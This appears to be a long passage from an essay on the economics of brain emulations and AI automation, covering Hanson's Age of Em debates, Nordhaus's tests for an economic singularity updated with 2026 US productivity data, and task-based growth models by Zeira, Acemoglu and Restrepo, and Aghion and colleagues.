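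A better reason for confidence is that ems would behave like people, on whom social scientists have a great deal of data. Nobody has data on minds that engineers might one day design, which is why Hanson described the em scenario in 1994 as a crack of dawn in what was otherwise fog. Still, he thought his analysis would usefully inform only at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions held, and at least 10% in any case. According to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

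### Would ems resemble ordinary people?

Caplan objected to using data about people to predict how ems will behave. Hanson often predicts that ems will do something because humans usually do it, but he also says that investors will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. Caplan expected investors to choose the most "robot-like" people they could find, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain.

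He also expected ems to be slaves. On his blog Bet On It, he argued that humans would decide which brains to copy and would feel little sympathy for software. He thought that, apart from law and morality, slavery is unprofitable only because owners don't know what a worker can really do. Owners of ems could find out by threatening a few dozen copies with death and seeing what they achieve, and could then demand the same from every other copy.

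Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would be copied either from volunteers who expected decent treatment or from people killed against their will. In *The Future of Slavery* he argued from historical research that pain and close control worked best for owners in simple work such as mining or picking cotton. In complex jobs, owners usually gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned. He added that ems earning barely more than their running costs would leave an owner little to take. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in Hanson's survey of that research were wrong. Hanson's figure of about 10% for slaves in the American South is certainly far too low, since the 1860 census counted nearly a third of the people in the slave states as slaves.

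Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and soon produced a bomb. Hanson thought the few hundred most productive people alive were a better guide, and threats of pain do not motivate them. Caplan answered that those people are free to quit.

Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan picked out 23 statements and judged the book about 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson rescored Caplan's answers at 63% wrong, or 31% without the premise that ems are robot-like. The exercise shows how much of the book's social detail depends on that premise, but it doesn't test whether the premise is true.

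Hanson's point about volunteers applies only to the earliest ems. He admitted that if a single productive em became a slave somewhere that allowed slavery, its copies could fill a whole sector. The outcome then depends on whether coerced copies produce more than free ones, and neither man had evidence about workers whom an employer can test a thousand times and restore afterwards. In his 2008 essay Hanson himself had imagined a world of "trillions of copies each of a few very docile human minds". The book's chapters on friendship, status and politics depend on the answer, but low wages, fast growth, large cities and training one em to make many copies do not.

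### Would they stay that way?

Alexander accepted most of Hanson's account of how ems would live at first, but doubted they would remain human for long. Hanson allows for small adjustments to em minds. An employer could test an adjustment on thousands of copies, discard the copies that went mad, and keep the adjustments that raised output. Alexander expected employers to remove sexual desire, apply the equivalent of stimulants without the side effects, and control the part of the brain that makes work feel rewarding. The economy would then consist of minds that think only about their current task, and perhaps nobody would be left to enjoy what it produces.

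In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that this underrates how useful human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and people who attend to colleagues often outperform those who attend only to the task. He pointed out that Alexander, who had a demanding job and wrote long essays in his free time, was the kind of worker an em economy would copy with few changes.

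This is a good argument about the early em era, the only period Hanson applied it to. But two years at 1,000 times human speed amount to 2,000 years of research on brains that anyone can copy and experiment on. A commenter on the same post noted that an em needing 10% less computing power for the same work could take over an industry, so the research would be very profitable. By Hanson's own argument about wages, employers would adopt any profitable change, whether or not it leaves ems recognisably human.

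Ems might also end their era by inventing a better kind of AI. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson considers the suggestion that a million brilliant ems, each running at a million times human speed, would do this almost at once. He answers that if half of em growth comes from making more ems, the economy doubles twice for every step of innovation, so ten steps take twenty doublings. Even so, if the economy doubles every month, twenty doublings take less than two years.

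### Which comes first?

Hanson's scenario depended on other kinds of AI developing slowly. In a talk, also called *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, the whole journey would take two to four centuries. He thought ems would be possible within about a century, when other AI would be less than halfway to human ability.

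Alexander objected that Hanson favoured informal conversations over published surveys, in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, and that Hanson had apparently asked no neuroscientists about ems. He added that engineers usually build something new before they can copy biology, as they did with aeroplanes. Hanson replied that he claimed less expertise on how likely ems were than on what they would do. Farrell (2016), in *The Age of Em Won't Happen*, agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that the scenario would not occur.

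The critics were right that trained AI systems would come before brain emulations. These systems now do much skilled work, while brain emulation remains a small research field. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Their overview, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. Faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

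In 2008 Hanson cited Blue Brain, a project to simulate part of a rodent's brain, as a sign of progress. The European Union later pursued related goals in its Human Brain Project, with about €1 billion over a decade, but several proved harder to reach than expected. Researchers have since mapped the wiring of whole insect brains, but a wiring map doesn't show how the brain behaves when it runs.

The cost of mapping also rises steeply with brain size. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging its brain would cost $200–300 million, and having people check the computer's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. At the same cost per neuron, checking a human brain would cost roughly $9–26 trillion. Better software could cut this enormously, so ems may depend on the kind of AI that Hanson expected to come after them. The Allen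 Institute, one of whose scientists worked on Schons's report, thinks human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

### When the copied workers are trained AI systems

Hanson saw early that parts of his analysis might also apply to AI built as ordinary software, and in May 2015 he proposed a study of such AI in *Detailed Description of "AI as Software Broad Analysis"*. The economics of copying carries over almost unchanged. A company trains a system once, at great expense, and then runs as many copies as it has hardware for. Customers have little reason to use the second-best system if the best costs the same, so a few systems can do most of the work.

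The lawyer's minimum of $6,000 disappears, because the software doesn't have to agree to be copied. Competition can push the price of its work down to the cost of running it, although the owner will try to charge more to recover the cost of training. Hanson expected the same of ems in 1994, when he compared them to the software industry. But an em would receive a wage and might save some of it, whereas all the income from a trained system goes to its owners and suppliers.

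His forecast for human wages is less secure. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), he explained that ems would replace people in nearly every job at once because they are so similar to people. If machines are very different from humans, he said, it is more plausible that humans and machines will each have many jobs they do better. Trained systems differ from humans in this way, since they can be excellent at programming and poor at repairing a roof, whereas an em with a suitable body would bring a person's experience of handling physical things. Automation therefore spreads unevenly across tasks, and people may earn more for a while in the tasks it reaches last.

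In the 2008 essay, Hanson argued that very rapid growth requires only machines, not necessarily ems, that do most important mental tasks as well as humans. But he also described tasks as mostly complements, so the ones machines still do badly could hold back the rest.

Of all his arguments, his reasons for expecting peace between ems and humans apply least well to trained AI systems. He compared ems to short people, who don't plot to kill tall people because the two groups live together as friends and relatives and rely on the same laws. Trained AI systems have no such ties, and no retirees of their own to protect.

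## Do economic data show a singularity approaching?

In Hanson's models, fast growth begins once machines can replace people. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, looked for signs of this change in economic statistics. In September 2015 he circulated a paper with a model in which growth speeds up without limit, and seven tests of whether the American economy resembled it. Five tests were negative and two were positive, but the trends behind the positive results were so slow that growth would not reach 20% a year for about a century.

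### Fast computers in a slow economy

Computers process information millions of billions of times faster and more cheaply than the quickest human calculators of the nineteenth century. Nordhaus pointed out that this may do little for the economy as a whole, because people still need food and firms still need labour, energy and materials. Cheaper information speeds up overall growth only if it can easily replace other goods in what people buy or other inputs in what firms produce.

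Take buying first. Suppose productivity grows at a rate h₁ in one industry and at a slower rate h₂ in another, and that prices follow costs. Spending on the first industry's product, relative to the second's, then grows at the rate

(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two products. When σ is below 1 this rate is negative, which is the Baumol effect.

Nordhaus's example is computers, whose price fell by about 10% a year relative to other goods in the decade after 2000. With an elasticity of 1.25, spending on them relative to everything else grows by 2.5% a year. A 2.0% share of spending rises to 2.6% in ten years, close to what happened. The shift raises the growth of total consumption from 1.20% to 1.26% a year. At that pace, computers would need about 155 years to take half of all spending. Even then, growth could never exceed 10%, the rate at which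 the fast industry improves. Nordhaus called this case a "demand-side Singularity" in the 2015 paper, but in the January 2017 revision he reserved the word "Singularity" for the case where information replaces other inputs in production.

### How growth loses its ceiling

The production model is Solow's with one change, which is that technology improves only capital:

Y = F(A × K, L)

A is the quality of capital and grows at a constant rate h. People save a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, so capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ. If α is the capital share and n the growth rate of labour, output grows at

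g = α × (h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α) × n

The rest depends on how α changes. In a CES function, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to (AK/L)^ρ, where ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ. Each doubling of effective capital per worker therefore raises that ratio by 15% if the elasticity is 1.25 (ρ = 0.2) and lowers it by 16% if the elasticity is 0.8 (ρ = −0.25).

If the elasticity is exactly 1, the capital share stays constant and growth in output per worker settles at hα/(1 − α), which is 5% a year when h is 10% and the capital share is one third. If the elasticity is below 1, the capital share and growth in output per worker both fall towards zero, however fast computers improve.

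Above 1, the capital share approaches 100%. Output then becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, with c a constant, and the growth equation reduces to

g = h + sY/K − δ

Y/K equals cA, so it now rises at the rate h. With h at 10%, it doubles every seven years. If saving adds 10 percentage points to growth at some date, it adds 20 points seven years later and 40 points after fourteen. This is a Type I explosion, because growth is still finite at every date. Capital improves at a steady pace without anyone in the model becoming better at inventing, and the economy comes to consist almost entirely of capital.

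Nordhaus found this so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it was neither a mistake nor millennia away. With constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. His text gives no saving rate or starting capital share, but ordinary values produce a similar path. The table uses a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% a year, and starting capital equal to three years' output, with a 30% share of income.

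| Year | Capital share | Growth of output | Growth of wages | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 5% |
| 20 | 42% | 6% | 4.8% | 14% |
| 40 | 58% | 11% | 8.6% | 34% |
| 60 | 77% | 22% | 18% | 86% |
| 70 | 87% | 35% | 28% | 149% |

Wages rise, unlike in Hanson's basic model, because machines here are good but imperfect substitutes for people. In a CES function with this kind of progress, wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output per worker, or 80% as fast when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1.25. By year 60, output has grown about 290-fold and the labour share has fallen from 70% to about 23%, but the average wage is more than ninety times its starting level.

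Nordhaus also considered skilled and unskilled workers separately. If computers are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers but imperfect ones for skilled workers, unskilled wages fall, as in Hanson's model, while skilled wages soar. His precedent is the "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand until adding machines arrived around 1900. If computers replace skilled workers instead, everyone ends up in the jobs that remain, and wages are surprisingly equal.

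The last column of the table contradicts Nordhaus's claim that interest rates and the return on capital fall to zero as growth accelerates. In his equations the return is αY/K − δ, and both α and Y/K rise, so the return rises along with growth. A rising return on capital would therefore be an early sign of this kind of singularity, which he didn't test for.

### The seven tests

The data are American and mostly end between 2012 and 2014. Productivity here means multifactor (or total factor) productivity, the growth in output that increases in labour and capital do not explain.

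| Test | Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shares | Spending moves towards products whose prices fall fastest | From 1929 to 2012 it moved slightly the other way | Negative |
| Productivity | Growth accelerates | 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and no faster after 1990 | Negative |
| Capital share | Rises towards 100% | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
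| Capital prices | Fall ever faster relative to wages | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000, 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Capital-output ratio | Rises rapidly | Fell 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | Negative |
| Information capital | Approaches 100% of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages | Growth accelerates | 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |

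For the spending test, Nordhaus compared changes in price with changes in spending share across as many as 90 categories of consumption. When he pooled all periods, a category whose relative price rose by 1% gained about 0.2% in spending share, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8. For 1990 to 2013 alone, the estimated elasticity is about 1.2, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from 1. Among information products, the internet's share of spending grew quickly as its price fell, while video equipment got cheaper and lost share. Across a group of well-measured industries, the shift towards slow ones reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and petrol accounted for nearly all of that.

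Even the slow fall in the price of capital relative to wages mostly reflects rising wages. Wages grew faster than this relative price fell, so capital as a whole didn't get cheaper compared with output. Computers did, but buildings make up most of the capital stock.

The capital-output ratio, which Nordhaus measured after official adjustments for quality, gives the clearest negative result. In the simulated economy above, effective capital grows about 8% a year faster than output from the start. In the American data, total capital grew more slowly than output in all three periods. Only information capital grew faster than output, and by a shrinking margin. The ratio of software to output rose by 18% a year before 1990, 10% in the 1990s and 3% after 2000.

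### How far away were the positive results?

To estimate dates from the two positive tests, Nordhaus used his simulation, in which growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%. If the actual share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. His summary table rounds this 85-year wait to 100 years. Information capital would take about 140 years to reach 80% of the capital stock at its average growth rate since 1960, and more than four centuries at its slower rate since 1990.

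The first of these forecasts shouldn't use a straight line, because the capital share in the model doesn't rise by the same amount each year. In the table's simulated economy, it initially rises 0.49 points a year, almost exactly the American rate. Extending that trend from year zero would put the share at 80% after 102 years, but it gets there after about 63. If the American capital share rose for the reason Nordhaus's model describes, his method would have put the date several decades too late.

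There are good reasons to doubt that automation caused the rise. Growth in the simulated economy picks up by half a percentage point in the first five years, but US growth showed no such increase between 2000 and 2014. The rise also has possible explanations that don't require machines to replace workers. Nordhaus himself thought that housing and measurement problems might explain much of it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats this warning and adds that part of the increase may come from markups, the margin between prices and costs that firms with market power can charge.

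The information-capital test has a different weakness. It measures the value of computers and software as a share of the capital stock, but computers wear out fast, so a small stock of them can earn a lot of income. Suppose computers lose a quarter of their value each year. In an economy with no overall growth and a capital stock worth three years of output, keeping 80% of that stock in computers would require spending 60% of output on replacements every year. Information could dominate production long before its share of the stock came near 80%.

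### What changed between 2015 and 2021

The January 2017 revision has six tests, all on the production side. Nordhaus kept the spending test in the paper but no longer counted it, because it concerns a kind of growth that cannot become a singularity. He moved the tests of capital prices and wages to the appendix and replaced them with a direct test of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which he scored as ambiguous, and a test for mismeasurement, which he scored as negative. Four of the six tests were now negative or ambiguous, and the same two as before were positive.

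The elasticity test matters most because the model produces a singularity only if the elasticity is above 1. Nordhaus estimated it from American data for 1948 to 2014. He got 1.08 or 1.12 when he assumed that technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 or 0.75 when he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. The published estimates he reviewed range from 0.7 to 1.25, and he concluded that nobody can reliably distinguish the elasticity from 1. But his model assumes a strong and steady bias, since only capital improves. The estimates that allow for a bias, which are below 1, therefore seem the right ones to compare with it, unless the official capital figures already include the improvement in quality.

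The figures for information capital alone were more favourable to a singularity. Computers, software and research together took a growing share of the capital stock as their prices fell, which suggests an elasticity above 1. But after 2000 computers' share shrank even as they kept getting cheaper, which suggests an elasticity of about 0.6.

Nordhaus published the paper in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. In the introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he calls his conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warnings. In Nordhaus's archive for the article, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the productivity spreadsheet dates from September 2019, but the spreadsheets on capital and consumer spending date from June 2014. The capital and consumer spending tests therefore appear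 to predate almost all of the rise of modern machine learning.

### Could bad measurement hide the growth?

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that productivity was exploding in Silicon Valley and that statisticians had no good way to measure it. A smartphone replaces a camera, a map and a torch, but the national accounts record little of the benefit if the phone's price stays the same. Statisticians then overstate inflation and understate growth.

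Nordhaus replied that mismeasuring information technology makes total growth look too low only when consumers buy the technology. Businesses bought 77% of it in 2002, and their gains are counted in what they produce. If an airline uses mismeasured software to fill its planes, for example, the extra passengers still appear in the airline's output. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that official figures understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, which he considered an upper limit, and calculated that total growth would be understated by 0.025% a year.

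That figure is wrong by a factor of ten, because 2.5% of 10% is 0.25%. The mistake remains in the 2017 revision, next to a similar calculation that Nordhaus did correctly. That calculation shows that an error of 2 points a year in telecommunications, a sector of about the same size, lowers measured growth by 0.05 points, so an error five times as large must lower it by about 0.25 points.

The result of a second calculation in the 2015 paper also seems too low. Nordhaus estimates the value of the free time that 245 million adults spend online, assuming that each spends half an hour a day and that each hour is worth $9 more than what they would otherwise have done. He gets a little over $135 billion for 2015, or 0.7% of GDP, but his assumptions give about $400 billion, as though he had divided by three twice. With the higher figure, the missing growth over the twenty years from 1995 averages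 0.11 percentage points a year instead of 0.04.

Nordhaus was wrong to say that a quarter of a percentage point "hardly makes a dent" in the slowdown, because productivity is growing by little more than 1% a year. His main conclusion still holds, because adding the same error to every year's growth doesn't make growth accelerate, and because earlier inventions had large unmeasured benefits too. Following the economic historian Robert Gordon, he mentions indoor plumbing, anaesthetics, antibiotics and the zip.

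The 2017 revision adds a better test. If statisticians were badly underestimating the computers that other industries use, those industries would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity should accelerate. Nordhaus looked at more than thirty industries from 1987 to 2014. Productivity grew fastest among makers of computers and electronics, averaging 7.6% a year, followed by air transport at 2.7%. But growth in computers and electronics slowed from 11.0% a year before 2000 to 4.5% after. Productivity did accelerate in some industries, including fishing, but the heavy users of information technology did no better as a group than the rest.

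### Slow trends and sudden changes

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson accepted these results but noted that Nordhaus's model is far from the only possible one, so evidence against it is not evidence against every economic singularity. He thought the model set a good standard because it makes predictions that data can reject. He also counted estimates that put the elasticity of substitution below 1 as another failure of the model, and asked whether anyone had a simple model that fitted the data better.

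His own model of machine labour is a candidate, and none of the seven tests would have given advance warning of the singularity it describes. Until machine workers become cheap enough to build, productivity, wages and the capital share behave as they always have. Wages then fall, which would count as evidence against a singularity under Nordhaus's wage test.

Nordhaus illustrates the same difficulty with airline pilots. When an airliner goes from two pilots to one, output per pilot doubles. When it goes from one to none, output per pilot becomes infinite. Nothing about the first change shows how different the second will be. He used the example to explain why superintelligent machines would differ from steam engines, but it also shows why a break might follow decades of steady statistics.

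In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant took the tests as some evidence against an early singularity, but objected that they rest on a short run of data and strong assumptions about how technology works. The same person thought current stagnation should add at least 20 to 40 years to the date in Roodman's model, which doesn't account for whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down. Davidson considers a related objection, that AI would transform some industries before the whole economy and that no industry was yet growing explosively. He finds it plausible, but thinks it mainly lowers the chance of explosive growth before 2050.

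This seems about right for 2021, when few firms had machines that could do general office work. The tests are good evidence that the gradual process in Nordhaus's model was not under way. They have little bearing on a change that begins when machines reach a certain level of ability, because the elasticity of substitution they rely on describes past machines. The tests are therefore worth repeating now that the machines are different.

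### The American figures for 2026

Three of the tests can use data from a single official release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. It measures labour productivity, or output per hour, in businesses outside farming. Labour productivity grows faster than total factor productivity when workers get more equipment, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in Nordhaus's productivity test.

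| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | Up 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% a year on average since 1947 |
| Labour productivity since late 2019 | 2.3% a year | 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019 |
| Labour share | 52.7% of output | The lowest since the series began in 1947 |
| Hourly pay after inflation | Up 0.7% in a year | Productivity rose more than three times as fast |

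Productivity growth has risen from 1.5% to 2.3% a year since Nordhaus wrote, a larger increase than in the first five years of the simulated economy. But this brings growth back to its average since 1947, and the period of 2.3% growth began three years before the first widely used AI chatbots. For a singularity of the kind Nordhaus described, growth would have to rise well past that average and keep rising.

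The release also reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter alone, the fastest since the pandemic year of 2020. Annualizing a quarterly figure multiplies the three-month change, and any error in it, by about four. A month earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated 3.6% for the same quarter. The change over a full year is steadier, but the Bureau also raised that estimate, by 0.3 points from the 2.1% first reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

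The capital-share test is still positive, and more strongly so than in 2015. If labour receives 52.7%, everything else receives 47.3%. Nordhaus found that this second share rose by about 0.42 percentage points a year in this part of the economy after 2000. At that pace, it would reach 80% a little after 2100, much as he predicted. Over the last year, pay per unit of output rose by 1.8% while consumer prices rose by about 3.5%. If businesses' own prices kept up with consumer prices, the labour share fell by about 0.9 points, twice the earlier pace. At that rate, the capital share would reach 80% in 36 years, but one year is too short to establish a trend.

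Wages still fail the test. In Nordhaus's simulation, productivity growth of 2.4% would bring wage growth of about 1.9%, but wages grew only 0.7%. Taken literally, his model would need an elasticity of about 3.4 to produce a gap that wide, far above any estimate he reviewed. A simpler explanation is that profit margins grew. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% in a year, while their labour cost per unit fell slightly. Firms may be keeping the gains from AI or just charging more relative to their costs, and the aggregate figures don't show which.

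The gains are also uneven. Output per hour rose by 5.0% over the year in those corporations but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019, compared with a long-run average of 2.0%. This pattern fits an early effect of AI, which so far does much more office work than factory work. But manufacturing productivity was stagnant for more than a decade before that, so its weakness needs another explanation.

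### Building data centres is not the same as becoming more productive

A boom in AI investment can raise output and even labour productivity without AI making any other industry more efficient. Growth accounting separates the two:

growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + α × growth of capital per hour

Labour productivity can rise because firms buy more equipment for each hour of work. Only growth in total factor productivity shows that the economy is getting more out of the same labour and capital, and the quarterly productivity release doesn't include it.

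Spending on data centres first enters GDP as investment, while builders are still at work. It raises American output by less than the amount spent, because GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that goes on imported chips, GDP rises by only $4 billion. Construction adds hours of work as well as output, so it may not raise output per hour.

Once the data centre is running, its services count as output. Suppose firms spend an extra 1% of GDP on computers that lose a quarter of their value each year, and investors want a 10% return. The computers must earn 35% of their cost annually, or 0.35% of GDP. If hours of work don't change, measured productivity rises by 0.35%, but five sevenths of that only covers depreciation, which GDP doesn't subtract. If labour income stays the same, the capital share also rises by almost 0.2 points, close to half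 a year's worth of the trend on which Nordhaus based his date of 2100.

A large building programme can thus improve the scores on productivity, the capital share and information capital at once, though its effect on information capital is smaller than one might expect. If information-processing equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, steady spending of 2% of output on it, more than the United States spent in 2024, supports a stock worth about 8% of annual output. That is less than 3% of a total capital stock worth three years of output. Spending would have to grow many times over before information capital's share approached 80%.

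Heavy spending on chips while computing gets cheaper is nonetheless consistent with an elasticity above 1, and it would reverse the decline in computers' share that Nordhaus found after 2000. But investors buy chips for the income they expect, and they may be wrong. His comparison of industries offers a better check. If AI is raising efficiency, total factor productivity should accelerate among the firms that use it, such as insurers, law firms and hospitals, as well as among those that make chips or run data centres. The gains should also last. If investment stopped, most of the productivity gained from extra computers would disappear within a few years as they wore out, but better ways of working would remain.

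## How did automation enter growth theory?

Nordhaus's model has one kind of capital, one kind of labour and a fixed elasticity of substitution between them, so it leaves out which jobs machines take over and when. Other economists divide production into tasks. People do each task until someone invents a machine for it, and then capital does it. Hanson's ranking of jobs is one such model, but growth theorists built on another, which Joseph Zeira of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published in 1998. They later treated AI as the latest stage of a process that began about two centuries ago with spinning machines and steam engines.

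### Zeira's model of tasks

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Zeira set out to explain why income gaps between countries are so large and persistent. In his model, inventions save labour but require more capital, so firms adopt them only where wages are high, much as Ricardo had argued. Productive countries therefore mechanise first, which makes them more productive still. Nakamura and Zeira add in *Automation and Unemployment* (2018) that mechanisation raises wages in the tasks people still do, which makes further machines worth buying.

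Aghion and colleagues reduce the model to a few lines. Each task has an exponent that measures its importance, and the exponents add up to 1. With three equally important tasks, output is

Y = A × X₁^(1/3) × X₂^(1/3) × X₃^(1/3)

where A is technology and each X is the amount of a task that gets done. One worker produces one unit of a task that machines can't do, and one unit of capital produces one unit of a task that they can. If machines can do only the first task, all the capital goes there and the workers split evenly between the other two:

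Y = A × K^(1/3) × (L/2)^(2/3)

Apart from a constant, this is the production function used earlier for the Solow model. More generally, if the tasks that machines do have a combined importance of α,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α here is the share of tasks that are automated, rather than a number chosen to fit the data as in the Solow model. It rises with every task that machines take over. If markets are competitive, α is also capital's share of income.

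In steady growth, capital grows as fast as output. If technology grows at rate g, output per person then grows at

g / (1 − α)

The division by 1 − α comes from saving. Better technology raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in new capital, which raises output again. This effect is larger when machines do a larger share of tasks. If technology grows 1% a year, output per person grows 1.5% a year when machines do a third of tasks, 3% when they do two thirds and 10% when they do nine tenths.

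### A century of automation and steady growth

By this formula, a century of automation should have raised both growth and the capital share. Combine harvesters replaced people who threshed grain by hand, and software replaced typists and travel agents. If the automated share had risen from one third to two thirds over the twentieth century, both growth and the capital share should have doubled. Yet Charles Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that output per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The capital share has averaged about 35% since 1950.

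Nakamura and Zeira later acknowledged two shortcomings of Zeira's 1998 model. Total factor productivity never grows in it, and the labour share eventually falls to zero. Adding the technology term A, as Aghion and colleagues do, fixes the first. Economists have proposed two main ways to avoid the second.

### New tasks for people

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose model was discussed earlier as a reason wages might not fall, proposed that people gain new tasks as well as losing old ones to automation. In the first draft of *The Race between Machine and Man* (2015), new tasks are more complex versions of existing ones, and people tend to be better at them than machines.

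Suppose an economy has 90 tasks, of which machines do 30. In a typical year, machines take over one human task, a new human task appears, and an old machine task becomes obsolete. At the end of the year, machines still do 30 of the 90 tasks. Automation never stops, but the automated share stays at a third, so the capital share and the growth rate stay constant.

This requires automation and the invention of new tasks to keep pace with each other, and Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why they might. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to what it produces, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent tasks that use people. But in a plain-language summary of their work, they stress that nothing guarantees this balance, and their own evidence suggests that it has shifted toward automation. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributes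 slower employment growth in the United States over the previous three decades partly to faster automation and partly to weaker creation of new tasks.

### The 2017 conference

In September 2017 the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of American academic economists, held a conference in Toronto on the economics of AI. Philippe Aghion, who has since shared a Nobel prize for his work on innovation and growth, wrote a paper for it with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Their conference draft is dated 11 September and marked "Preliminary and Incomplete".

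Its first page cites Good, Vinge and Kurzweil on singularities, and Nordhaus for an economist's overview. The published chapter also credits earlier mathematical work on infinite growth in finite time to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. The draft discussed singularities last, after a long discussion of how AI might change firms. In the version issued in the Bureau's working paper series in October, Aghion and colleagues moved singularities ahead of firms, right after the sections on automating production and research.

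Hanson and Nordhaus had already built growth models with singularities. Aghion and colleagues modeled the singularity in the same framework as earlier automation, such as the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the computer chip. In that framework, a forecast like Kurzweil's becomes a claim about how many tasks machines can do and how easily one task replaces another. The framework also requires a model of AI to fit the past, including the long period when automation didn't speed up growth.

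### The race between automation and falling prices

Their answer to the puzzle is that tasks are complements. Zeira's formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks, so each task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes. Aghion and colleagues use a CES function with an elasticity below 1 instead. Write β for the automated share and ρ for (σ − 1)/σ, as before, where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/β, and each human task gets L/(1 − β). Output is

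Y = A × [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1 − β) × (L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. Holding A at 1, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

Suppose an economy starts with one unit of labour, two units of capital and half of all tasks automated. Capital then quadruples in every scenario, but the amount of further automation differs.

| Case | Automated share | Capital | Output | Capital share | Wage |
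|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 33% | 1.8 |
| No further automation | 50% | 8 | 3.6 | 11% | 3.2 |
| Some automation | 67% | 8 | 6.0 | 33% | 4.0 |
| More automation | 80% | 8 | 8.3 | 67% | 2.8 |

Without further automation, quadrupling capital raises output by only a third. Machine-made goods become very cheap, and the Baumol effect cuts their share of spending to one ninth.

Automating more tasks pushes the other way, because it moves spending from human tasks to machines. The two forces exactly offset each other when the automated share rises to 67%, and automation wins when it rises to 80%. In general,

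capital share / labour share = (β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

The first factor rises with automation, while the second falls as capital accumulates, because ρ is negative. Aghion and colleagues say economists can't predict which factor will change faster because they don't know enough about how automation happens.

The wage column shows that more automation can raise or lower wages. Increasing automation from 50% to 67% raises the wage, because each remaining human task gets more labour and output grows a lot. Increasing it further to 80% lowers the wage, but not below its starting level.

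### Why automation acts like better labour

It seems natural to think of automation as making capital more productive. In this model, it does the opposite. The production function can also take the form

Y = A × F(B × K, C × L)

where F is an ordinary CES function, B equals 1/β^(1/(1−σ)) and C equals 1/(1 − β)^(1/(1−σ)). B measures how much each unit of capital counts for, and C does the same for labour. More automation lowers B and raises C. With an elasticity of 0.5, raising the automated share from 50% to 67% makes each worker count for 2.25 times as much as before, and each machine for a little over half as much.

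This happens because automation spreads the existing workers over fewer tasks and the existing machines over more. Suppose twelve workers handle six tasks, two to a task. If machines take over two of the tasks, each of the other four gets three workers. Hiring six more workers instead would have had the same effect on those four tasks. When tasks are complements, the shortage of human work holds production back, so relieving it is worth more than the capital that moves to the new tasks. (Automation raises output only if there is more capital on each automated task than labour on each human one, which is true throughout the table.) With an elasticity above 1, the result reverses and automation acts like better capital.

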